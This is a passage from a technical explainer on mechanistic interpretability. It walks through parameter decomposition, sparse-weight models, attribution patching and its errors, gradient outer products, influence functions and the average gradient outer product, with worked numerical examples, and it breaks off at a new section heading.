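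However, any matrix of rank two or more has infinitely many such splits. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, is the sum of two pieces, one that reads and writes along (1, 0) and one that does so along (0, 1). It is also the sum of two pieces that read and write along the diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). On the input (1, 0), the first split uses only one piece, while the second uses both, which write (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). If the network's only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first split is the better explanation because each input needs just one piece. If inputs point in every direction, neither split is better. Parameter decomposition therefore has to use data as well as the weights to choose a split.

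Two earlier methods introduced most of these ideas in 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition made every component a vector with one entry for every weight in the network, so each component took up as much memory as the network. Stochastic parameter decomposition switched to rank-one pieces and removed them at random to test whether the network needed them. Both worked mainly on toy models. VPD adds a search for the most damaging removals and a penalty on pieces that do more than one job.

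### Why every combination must be removable

For each piece and each token, a second network outputs a causal importance g between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 means that removing the piece would change the model's output. An importance of 0 means that one should be able to remove it, wholly or partly, without any effect. To test this, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask m before adding the pieces back together:

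m = g + (1 − g)·r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ·Δ

If g is 1, the mask is 1 and the piece stays. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The remainder Δ always has importance 0. If the importances are right, the model with weights W′ should give nearly the same output as the original for every choice of r.

Removing all the unimportant pieces at once would be an easier test, but a false decomposition can pass it. Suppose the network has a weight of 2, and a decomposition splits it into 2, 5 and −5. The network has no mechanisms corresponding to the 5 and −5, but the decomposition passes the easier test because removing both together changes nothing. Only the stricter test reveals the error, because removing just the 5 leaves −3 and removing just the −5 leaves 7.

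Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version of the same failure. A decomposition could have a separate component for every training example, with weights that reproduce the right output on that example, and each component could be labeled important only on its own example. With all the other components removed, the decomposition would look perfect, even though it would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network computes its output. Under the stricter test, the components for other examples could be partly switched on, and they would ruin the output.

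The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of larger sets of inputs, and in principle into an explanation of the whole network. This works because, if the unimportant pieces make no difference in any combination, the pieces needed for one input can stay on while the model processes another.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so VPD samples some by drawing r at random and finds others by adjusting r with gradient ascent, the reverse of gradient descent, to make the output as wrong as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues found that random removals alone weren't enough, because a decomposition could do well on average while some combinations made its predictions worse than random guessing.

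The training loss has five terms. It adjusts the pieces and the importance network together, while the original model stays fixed.

- The adversarial term is the KL divergence between the original model's output and the masked model's output, with r chosen to make it large. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical.
- The random term is the same divergence with r drawn at random.
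- The importance term adds up gᵖ over all pieces and averages it over tokens, which rewards using few pieces. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the term closer to a plain count of the pieces in use.
- The frequency term charges extra for pieces that are important often. It multiplies each piece's total importance s in a batch by log₂(1 + s).
- The remainder term is the average squared entry of Δ, which pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights.

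Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency term because they saw single pieces performing two unrelated computations, one when the incoming dot product was positive and the other when it was negative. If such a piece is important on four tokens in a batch, the importance term is 4. It is also 4 for two pieces that are each important on two of those tokens, so it doesn't favor splitting the piece. The frequency term is 4 × log₂5 ≈ 9.3 for the single piece and 2 × 2 × log₂3 ≈ 6.3 for the pair, so it favors splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a piece is, and they aren't confident that this penalty is the best choice.

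The importance network is also a transformer. Its listed dimensions imply around 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. Researchers don't have to understand this network or trust its outputs, because the masks test those outputs, but its size shows how much computation the method needs.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces they allowed remained in use. An average of 205 pieces had an importance above zero on each token.

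| Weights in use | Loss on new text | Training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column compares each loss with the original model's training history. An increase from 2.71 to 3.02 is larger than it may look, because the model had reached 3.02 after 8% of its training. The pieces marked as important therefore leave out much of what the model learned in the remaining 92%.

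The adversarial results are a more serious problem. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 1.4 after 40 steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. At 25, the masked model gives almost no probability to words that are likely under the original. The search can't reduce a piece with an importance of 1, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces strongly affect the output.

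Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every possible attack. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits each add a little interference, and most of it cancels out. A powerful enough search could change the output by removing all the pieces with negative interference and keeping all those with positive interference, without revealing any real fault in the decomposition. They limit this by making the evaluation search use one set of masks for a whole batch of texts. They still suspect that much better robustness is possible, but don't know how much is enough. Until that is known, it is uncertain whether explanations of individual prompts can be combined in the way the method intends.

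### Compared with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting parts. But the comparison measured the model's final output, which VPD is trained on, whereas transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's output.

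VPD's lead disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output as well. In one comparison, transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 and VPD raised it by 0.42. These transcoders were trained and tested on clean inputs, which are the original model's activations. When they instead received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with those errors did badly on clean inputs. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 with either kind of input.

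A replacement that performed the same computation as the original layer should do about equally well in both conditions. The transcoders had apparently adapted to one particular pattern of errors. This is good evidence that VPD stays closer to the original computation than transcoders trained on the final output. It is weaker evidence against transcoders trained in the usual way, because that training doesn't push them to compensate for one another's errors.

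VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the number of available pieces was raised from half the standard number to four times it, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (on a slightly different definition of "in use"), but the transcoders used nearly all the features available to them.

The number of pieces is stable, but the pieces themselves vary more between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues reran the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each piece to its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.13 for untrained pieces. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, at 0.81 for single-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, though they are unsure how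 much weight to give these figures. Even so, a particular piece may not be the only correct way to describe a mechanism.

### Attention across several heads

Decomposing the query and key matrices also splits the query-key matrix into pairs, each with one query piece and one key piece. A pair contributes to the attention score when its query piece is active at the current position and its key piece is active at the earlier one. How much it contributes depends on the overlap between the two pieces' write directions and on the distance between the two positions.

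In the second layer, one such pair is active on nearly every token and directs attention to the tokens just before the current one. Its weights are spread across several heads, and removing its query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had been attending to them. A single head is therefore the wrong unit for explaining this computation, although researchers usually attribute it to one "previous-token head" and this model has an obvious candidate.

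Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" with an earlier "it", which helps detect phrases such as "it is unusual". The pair sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. The query piece's read direction picks up most such verbs, including the one in "she is", but the piece usually has no causal importance there because it affects the output only when a matching key piece is active earlier in the text. Someone looking only at where the query piece is active would miss that condition.

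### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find which pieces are responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues kept them fixed and calculated new importance values for this one prediction. They did the calculation twice, once with random and adversarial removals and once without either.

Without the removals, six pieces were enough, and they form two pathways. In the gender pathway, two pieces in the first MLP layer respond to the word "princess", then a value piece and an output piece in the last attention layer carry the information that she is female to the position of "lost". In the other pathway, two pieces in the third MLP layer respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the intact model did. Removing the last piece of the gender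 pathway from the intact model changed its top prediction to "his", so that pathway also affects the intact model's computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the same analysis to "The prince lost his crown" and found a corresponding set of six pieces. When they used that set on the princess sentence, the model predicted "his". The gender pathway in this set was also less specific, with pieces active in both male and female contexts. This suggests that the model defaults to "his" unless something marks the subject as female.

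The six-piece explanation is easy to understand but badly incomplete. When the adversarial search could alter the other pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The version with adversarial removals kept 150 pieces and still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under the same kind of search. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six pieces raise the probability of "her" but don't suppress the pathways that would predict other words. They didn't try to explain the rest of the 150.

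This matters for circuit research because many methods look for the smallest set of parts that reproduces a behaviour. Such a set may do better than the whole model because it leaves out parts that compete with one another. Even the 150 pieces were an incomplete account, since the search still lowered the probability from 0.586.

### Editing a piece by hand

If we know what a piece does, we should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Most colons aren't part of emoticons, so they couldn't simply link the colon to the letter "o". They found several pieces in the third MLP layer that are active on the first character of an emoticon but rarely on the same character elsewhere. Without further training, they kept the read direction of one of these pieces and replaced its write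 direction with one that raises the score of "o".

The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. When trained on ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit on the words near the emoticons but more on text in general. When trained on 947 examples, it had fewer on both. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this task because the model had pieces that seemed to handle emoticons and little else, so other edits may be harder. The result supports their account of the piece's role more than it supports hand editing as a good way to change a model.

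### Decomposing only what matters

Full decomposition takes a lot of compute even for a tiny model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the compute by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs. Everything else goes into the remainder Δ. On the chosen inputs, the adversarial search can remove Δ, so the pieces have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on, and the importance term discourages use of the pieces unless they are needed.

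The ordinary text is essential because training on the chosen inputs alone leaves each piece unconstrained in directions that those inputs never use. When Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this, the pieces reproduced the chosen outputs, but removing them badly damaged performance on other text.

After checking the method on toy models and short prompts, they applied it to the four-layer model on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. It found 1,638 pieces with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language they tested. On English, it tended to predict "the" over and over.

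The next experiment used a model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. The inputs were two common lines of Python, "import numpy as", which programmers complete with "np", and "import pandas as", which they complete with "pd". The method found 248 pieces. Removing the pieces specific to the two lines erased both completions and left other predictions almost unchanged.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also picked two pairs of pieces in advance, each with one piece for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in the middle of real code. They tried no other pairs. The swap is stronger evidence than successful removal, because training selects pieces that withstand removal but never includes swaps.

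The chosen data can distort the pieces, though. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 77 pieces when they applied the method to the same two lines in the four-layer model, but those lines use at least 1,708 pieces in the full decomposition. The first count is lower partly because two mechanisms that are always active together on the chosen inputs can merge into one piece.

The method may also miss backup mechanisms. If a model has two ways of producing the same answer, the importance term favours keeping one and leaving the other in the catch-all. A preliminary test found signs of this in the CSS decomposition, but not in the one for numpy and pandas. Full decomposition has the same problem, which remains unsolved for both methods. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would require finding every copy of it.

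In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that pieces be removable and approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This also gives a sum of rank-one pieces, but each piece reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. The method needed less than 1% of the data that transcoders and VPD used to imitate a matrix equally well, and its circuits typically had fewer connections. It worked on a single matrix from Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but Yan and colleagues replaced every attention and MLP matrix only in the much smaller GPT-2 Small, and they had to fine-tune the result.

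In these tests, VPD's original training objective didn't approximate single matrices well enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so Yan and colleagues used a modified version. Their own method is far easier to apply to large models, but it only requires that its pieces be sparse and approximate the matrix. The fitting doesn't test whether the network uses the pieces separately.

### Training networks with readable weights

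Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by training a network whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

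They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in two steps:

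1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

The complete circuit has nine connections. Its main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough that one might find such a circuit from the weights without choosing the task first. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied closely.

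One of those circuits determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This description of the weights predicts a mistake on inputs outside the original task. In a very long nested list, the average should fall and the model should close only one bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed that it did, and very long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability.

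Individual weights are also easier to interpret in sparse models. In the test by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 15% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues had a reliable rule. The fairest comparison is between two other models, one sparse and one dense, with the same architecture and trained on the same stories. The share was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no short rule that passed the test.

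The main drawback of sparse models is that they are less capable. For a model of a given size, making more of the weights zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

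They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. In the sparse model, they found the channel that represents the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. When they translated this change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models represent some of the same information, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit to process it.

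## Gradients: what a small change would do

Removing part of a network and running it again shows what that part contributes, but a researcher has to repeat this for every part. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Testing each one would take 2.7 billion forward passes, but one backward pass gives a gradient for all of them.

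Gradients with respect to activations or inputs estimate how much each contributes to an output. Gradients with respect to weights show how training on an example would change the network. By comparing the weight gradients of two examples, researchers can predict how training on one would change the output on the other. These predictions are reliable for small enough changes, but researchers usually want to know about large ones, such as removing a neuron or leaving out a training example.

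### Gradient times change

To estimate the effect of changing an activation from a to a′, one multiplies the gradient by the change:

estimated effect = (∂M/∂a) · (a′ − a)

Here M is the number we want to explain, such as the loss or a logit difference. In the four-weight network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first unit's activation is −0.8 × 0.4 = −0.32. Removing the unit changes its activation by −0.5, so the loss should rise by 0.16. In fact, the output drops to 0 and the loss rises by 0.18, from 0.32 to 0.5.

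The estimate is too low because the gradient changes along the way. As the activation falls from 0.5 to 0, the output error grows from −0.8 to −1, and the gradient goes from −0.32 to −0.4. Its average is −0.36, and −0.36 × −0.5 gives exactly 0.18. Integrated gradients, a method published in 2017 by Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, uses this idea by averaging the gradient over points on a straight line between the two values. When researchers apply it to all of a network's inputs at once, the contributions add up to the total change in the output. But the contributions depend on the starting point the researchers choose, called the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, for example, a pixel that is already black gets a contribution of zero, even if the network relied on its blackness to identify the object.

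Attribution patching uses the simpler formula, with a′ taken from a second prompt. Neel Nanda popularised it as a substitute for activation patching that needs less compute. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the components. Researchers usually then run activation patching on the highest-scoring components. This catches components whose estimated scores were too high, but not important ones whose estimated scores were near zero.

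### Saturation, cancellation and later layers

The second unit of the small network shows how an important component can score zero. Its total is −0.3 on input 1 and 0.3 on input −1. Suppose we run the network on input 1 but patch in the total from input −1. ReLU is flat at −0.3, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero. But the patch actually switches the unit on, which raises the output from 0.2 to 0.41 and lowers the loss from 0.32 to about 0.17.

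This failure, called saturation, affects attention in transformers. If softmax already gives one position nearly all the weight, a small change to a query or key has almost no effect, but replacing that query or key with a different one can completely redirect the head's attention. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax with the new query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

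They also found errors where two effects of a component nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 10%, as 0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To avoid this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

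According to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, most of the error comes from the network's response in later layers, not from the nonlinearity of the component itself. They estimate the missing part from the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes:

correction = ½ · curvature · (a′ − a)²

In the small network, the curvature of the loss is 0.4² = 0.16, so the correction is ½ × 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.02, which is exactly the missing amount. In three families of language models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse.

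Some researchers had blamed the inaccuracy of attribution patching on layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by removing the step from GPT-2 Small and fine-tuning the model to work without it. Attribution patching was no more accurate than before.

### How accurate the estimates are in language models

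Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. They measured the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the table, "names" is the task of working out who receives something in a sentence such as "John gave a drink to", after the text has mentioned John and Mary.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
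|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7% | 0.6% | not tested |
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 69% | 66% | 64% |

The correction helped in every case except Pythia-410M on names, where the change in activations was too large for a single step. Splitting the change into five steps reduced that error to 18%. Integrated gradients should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, so its large errors on factual recall are surprising. It also takes around 25 days of GPU time per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

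Errors of this size can change which components are included in a circuit. One attention head in GPT-2 detects repeated words and was the seventh most important head on the names task, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have missed it. Nineteen of those 20 heads were correct, so the method works well for making a shortlist.

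Results also depend heavily on which part of the model researchers look at. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.006 between attribution patching and real patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. They raised it to 0.956 by changing the backward pass to treat attention weights and some other nonlinear factors as constants. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.089 in a robot-control model. For one type of change, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the true effect was negative.

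The errors are fairly regular. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Measuring the errors on some prompts and correcting for them on others reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%. On a single prompt, the gain was at most 26% over using the same computation to check the highest scores. These corrections improve the estimate for each component separately, but a circuit can still fail when researchers patch everything outside it at once.

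### A weight gradient as a sum of outer products

Since each weight's gradient is an error signal times an activation, the gradients for a whole matrix form a table with one row per receiving unit and one column per sending unit. This table is the outer product of the two vectors, δaᵀ. If δ = (−1, 2) and a = (3, 0, 1), for example, the gradient is:

| | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Sender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
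| Receiver 1 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Receiver 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Every row is a multiple of a, and every column is a multiple of δ. A transformer applies the same matrix at each of the n tokens in a prompt, so changing a weight affects all of them, and the contributions add up:

∂L/∂W = δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + … + δₙaₙᵀ

A gradient with millions of entries therefore comes from only n pairs of vectors. In one step of training on a single token, gradient descent subtracts ηδaᵀ from W, so the layer's output for any later activation b changes by −η(a · b)δ. The direction of the change depends on the error δ, and its size depends on how closely b resembles the training activation a.

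Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, used this to read gradients as words. They took prompts such as "Obama grew up in", set a new target answer such as "Paris", and computed the gradient for one step of training. They multiplied the error signals by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token. In GPT-2, the error signals in most layers corresponded to "Paris" or to related words such as "Macron".

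The target appears so clearly because the backward pass starts from the output scores. The error signal for each token is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if it is the target. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, its error signal is −0.99, and the signals for all the other tokens add up to 0.99. Passing these signals back through the unembedding gives a weighted sum of token vectors, in which the weight on "Paris" is negative and by far the largest in size. The update reverses the sign, so Katz and colleagues looked at the lowest-scoring tokens. Residual connections then carry this vector back to earlier layers.

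The update adds or subtracts copies of the incoming activations in an MLP layer's first weight matrix, which changes how strongly each neuron fires on similar inputs. The change to the second matrix moves the layer's output towards the target word. Katz and colleagues call this "imprint and shift".

They tested the second half of the account by making the edit without a backward pass. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt, recorded the last token's activation at one MLP layer, and added the outer product of this activation and the target's token vector to the layer's second matrix. On 1,000 facts, this edit changed the answer to the exact prompt about as well as established editing methods did, but the leading method, ROME, was better at extending the change to paraphrases and leaving other facts unchanged. The edit linked an answer to a particular activation but did not fully teach the model the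 fact.

The account covers one step of plain gradient descent on one prompt. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its updates are not simple sums of n outer products. The vocabulary readings are also less clear in early layers. A later paper, *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024), extended the approach to attention layers. It showed that the backward pass implicitly computes its own attention matrix, and that adding information from this matrix to the forward pass can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

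### Predicting one example from another

The same formula can predict how a training step on one input changes the output on another. Training on x moves the weights along the gradient of f(x), the output on x. The effect on another input x′ depends on how much its own gradient overlaps with that one:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

change in f(x′) ≈ −η · (f(x) − target) · K(x, x′)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the weights, and K is the tangent kernel. (The second line assumes the squared loss. For other losses, the slope of the loss with respect to the output replaces the error.)

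In the four-weight network on input 1, increasing the first unit's input weight raises the output at a rate of 0.4, and increasing its output weight raises the output at a rate of 0.5. The second unit is off, so its two rates are 0. The kernel of the input with itself is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41. With a step size of 0.1 and an error of −0.8, the output should rise by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.0328, and it actually rises by 0.0341.

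| Input | Kernel with input 1 | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.0328 | 0.0341 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.0656 | 0.0682 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on input 1 changes the output on input 2 twice as much as the output on input 1, and does not change the output on input −1. The kernel therefore measures how similarly the network currently treats two inputs, which may have little to do with how similar they look to a person.

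The predictions are slightly low because the gradients change during the step. After the step, the kernel of input 1 with itself is about 0.48, up from 0.41. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives the same kind of prediction for classifiers and notes that the kernel can change throughout training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes this measured kernel from the better-known theoretical one, which describes infinitely wide networks. The measured kernel can be used for any network, but it predicts only the effect of the next small step.

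### Influence functions

Predicting one step doesn't explain which training examples are responsible for what a finished model does. If one example had been missing, the others might have made up for it. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate what would happen if we left an example out and trained the model again:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(train)

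Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a single example with respect to the weights. H, the Hessian, is a table of how fast each entry of the average training gradient changes as each weight changes. Like the tangent kernel, the estimate compares two gradients, but H⁻¹ reduces the influence of directions in which moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

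Suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs w for every input. If the training targets are 1, 2 and 6, the squared loss is lowest at their average, w = 3. The gradient on the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1, so removing that example should change w by −3/3 = −1, to 2. Retraining on the other two examples gives 1.5. The estimated change is a third too small because each of the three examples has a large effect on w. With 1,000 examples, it would be only 0.1% too small.

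For a language model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion rows and a billion columns. That is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it, compress the gradients, or add up effects along the training run. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways to test the resulting scores. The first is to retrain models on random subsets of the data and check whether the scores predict their outputs. The second is to check whether the scores rank passages known to support a fact above other passages. The second test takes less compute, but it assumes that the model learned the fact from the passages that state it.

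Until recently, the evidence from pretraining data was weaker than it looked. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of language models did not explicitly check whether high-scoring examples had the property being studied. A passage might score highly for a question about a capital city because it states the answer, or because it shares the question-and-answer format. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that somebody could choose whichever method supports their claim. An influence score is a reason to investigate a training example, but the real test is still to retrain the model without that example or a group of similar ones.

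### The average gradient outer product

Gradients with respect to the input can also help to explain the weights of a trained network. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a general rule for this, and *Science* published a later version in 2024 as *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*. The rule uses the average gradient outer product:

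G = average over the training inputs of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Each diagonal entry of G is the average squared sensitivity of the output to one input, such as a pixel. The corresponding entry of W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ holds the first layer's weights, is the sum of the squared weights that read from that pixel. The proposed rule, called the neural feature ansatz, is that the two tables are proportional, possibly after raising G to some power s:

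W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ Gˢ

The first layer's weights are largest for the inputs that affect the output most. Radhakrishnan and colleagues make the same claim for later layers, using the gradient with respect to each layer's input.

On four tasks classifying photographs of faces, the correlation between the two sides was at least 0.97 for the first layer. Across 121 classification tasks on tabular data, the median correlations were above 0.85. The tables also showed, unexpectedly, that a network that detected lipstick with 91% accuracy relied mostly on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips reduced accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, but replacing the eyes the same way reduced it by 27.

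Some of this agreement is automatic, because the weights appear on both sides of the comparison. By the chain rule, the input gradient is W₁ᵀ times the gradient g at the first layer's totals, so G = W₁ᵀ · (average of ggᵀ) · W₁. Better evidence that G captures something useful is that it also improves methods without a neural network. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard kernel method with a version that repeatedly reweights its inputs using G. Average accuracy on 120 datasets was 83.7% for the standard method and 85.1% with the reweighting.

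The power s depends on the network. Suppose each layer of a linear network with L layers multiplies its input by 0.8. The output gradient is 0.8ᴸ, so G is 0.8²ᴸ, and raising G to the power 1/L gives the squared weight, 0.8². Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that the power 1/L works in general for linear networks that start training with suitably balanced layers.

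They also found that no power works for a simple nonlinear network, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). Its W₁ᵀW₁ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the inputs are spread evenly over the four combinations of signs, the gradient is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), each a quarter of the time. Averaging the outer products of these gradients gives G, which has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. Although the network treats the two inputs separately, G is three times as large along (1, 1) as along (1, −1), and no positive power makes the two equal, as they are in W₁ᵀW₁. Wider networks can compute the same function with weights that satisfy the rule, so this example shows that the rule doesn't always hold, but not that it usually fails.

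Boix-Adsera and colleagues object that the rule began as an observation and has no general derivation. Their alternative starts from the weight gradient. Suppose training includes weight decay, a penalty of strength λ that pulls every weight towards zero. When training has fully settled, the penalty and the gradient of the loss must balance:

λW + average of δaᵀ = 0

W = −(1/λ) · average of δaᵀ

The finished weight matrix is therefore a sum of the same outer products that make up its gradient. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives an exact formula for WᵀW. A task with the target 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ was used to distinguish this formula from the ansatz. Nearly every training input was (1, 1, 0, 0), where only x₁ and x₂ affect the output, so they dominate G, but the network needs larger weights for x₃ and x₄. The similarity with the trained weights was below 0.07 for G and 0.994 for the exact formula.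 However, the exact formula matched the weights poorly for most of training and became accurate only near the end.

G can also leave out inputs that the network needs. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) constructs a task in which the first half of the input determines which number in the second half is the answer. Small changes to the first half don't affect the answer, so G leaves it out, even though the answer can't be determined without it. Mikhail Belkin, one of the researchers behind the rule, says in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn* that the rule explains "at least some" of how networks select what matters.

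The most basic limitation of G is that it depends only on the function from input to output. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a task that many sets of hidden neurons can solve perfectly. All of these solutions have the same G, so we cannot tell from G which one a network has learned. Gradient descent tended to find solutions whose individual neurons aligned with the relevant direction, and the representation it reached depended on the initial weights.

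## Update rules: how training builds a mechanism

Many different sets of weights can fit the same training data. The set a network learns depends on its starting weights and the update rule, so explaining why one mechanism formed rather than another requires following the updates through training. For a network with two weights, we can do this in a few lines of algebra, and several of the effects we find there also appear in larger networks.

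### Two weights in a row

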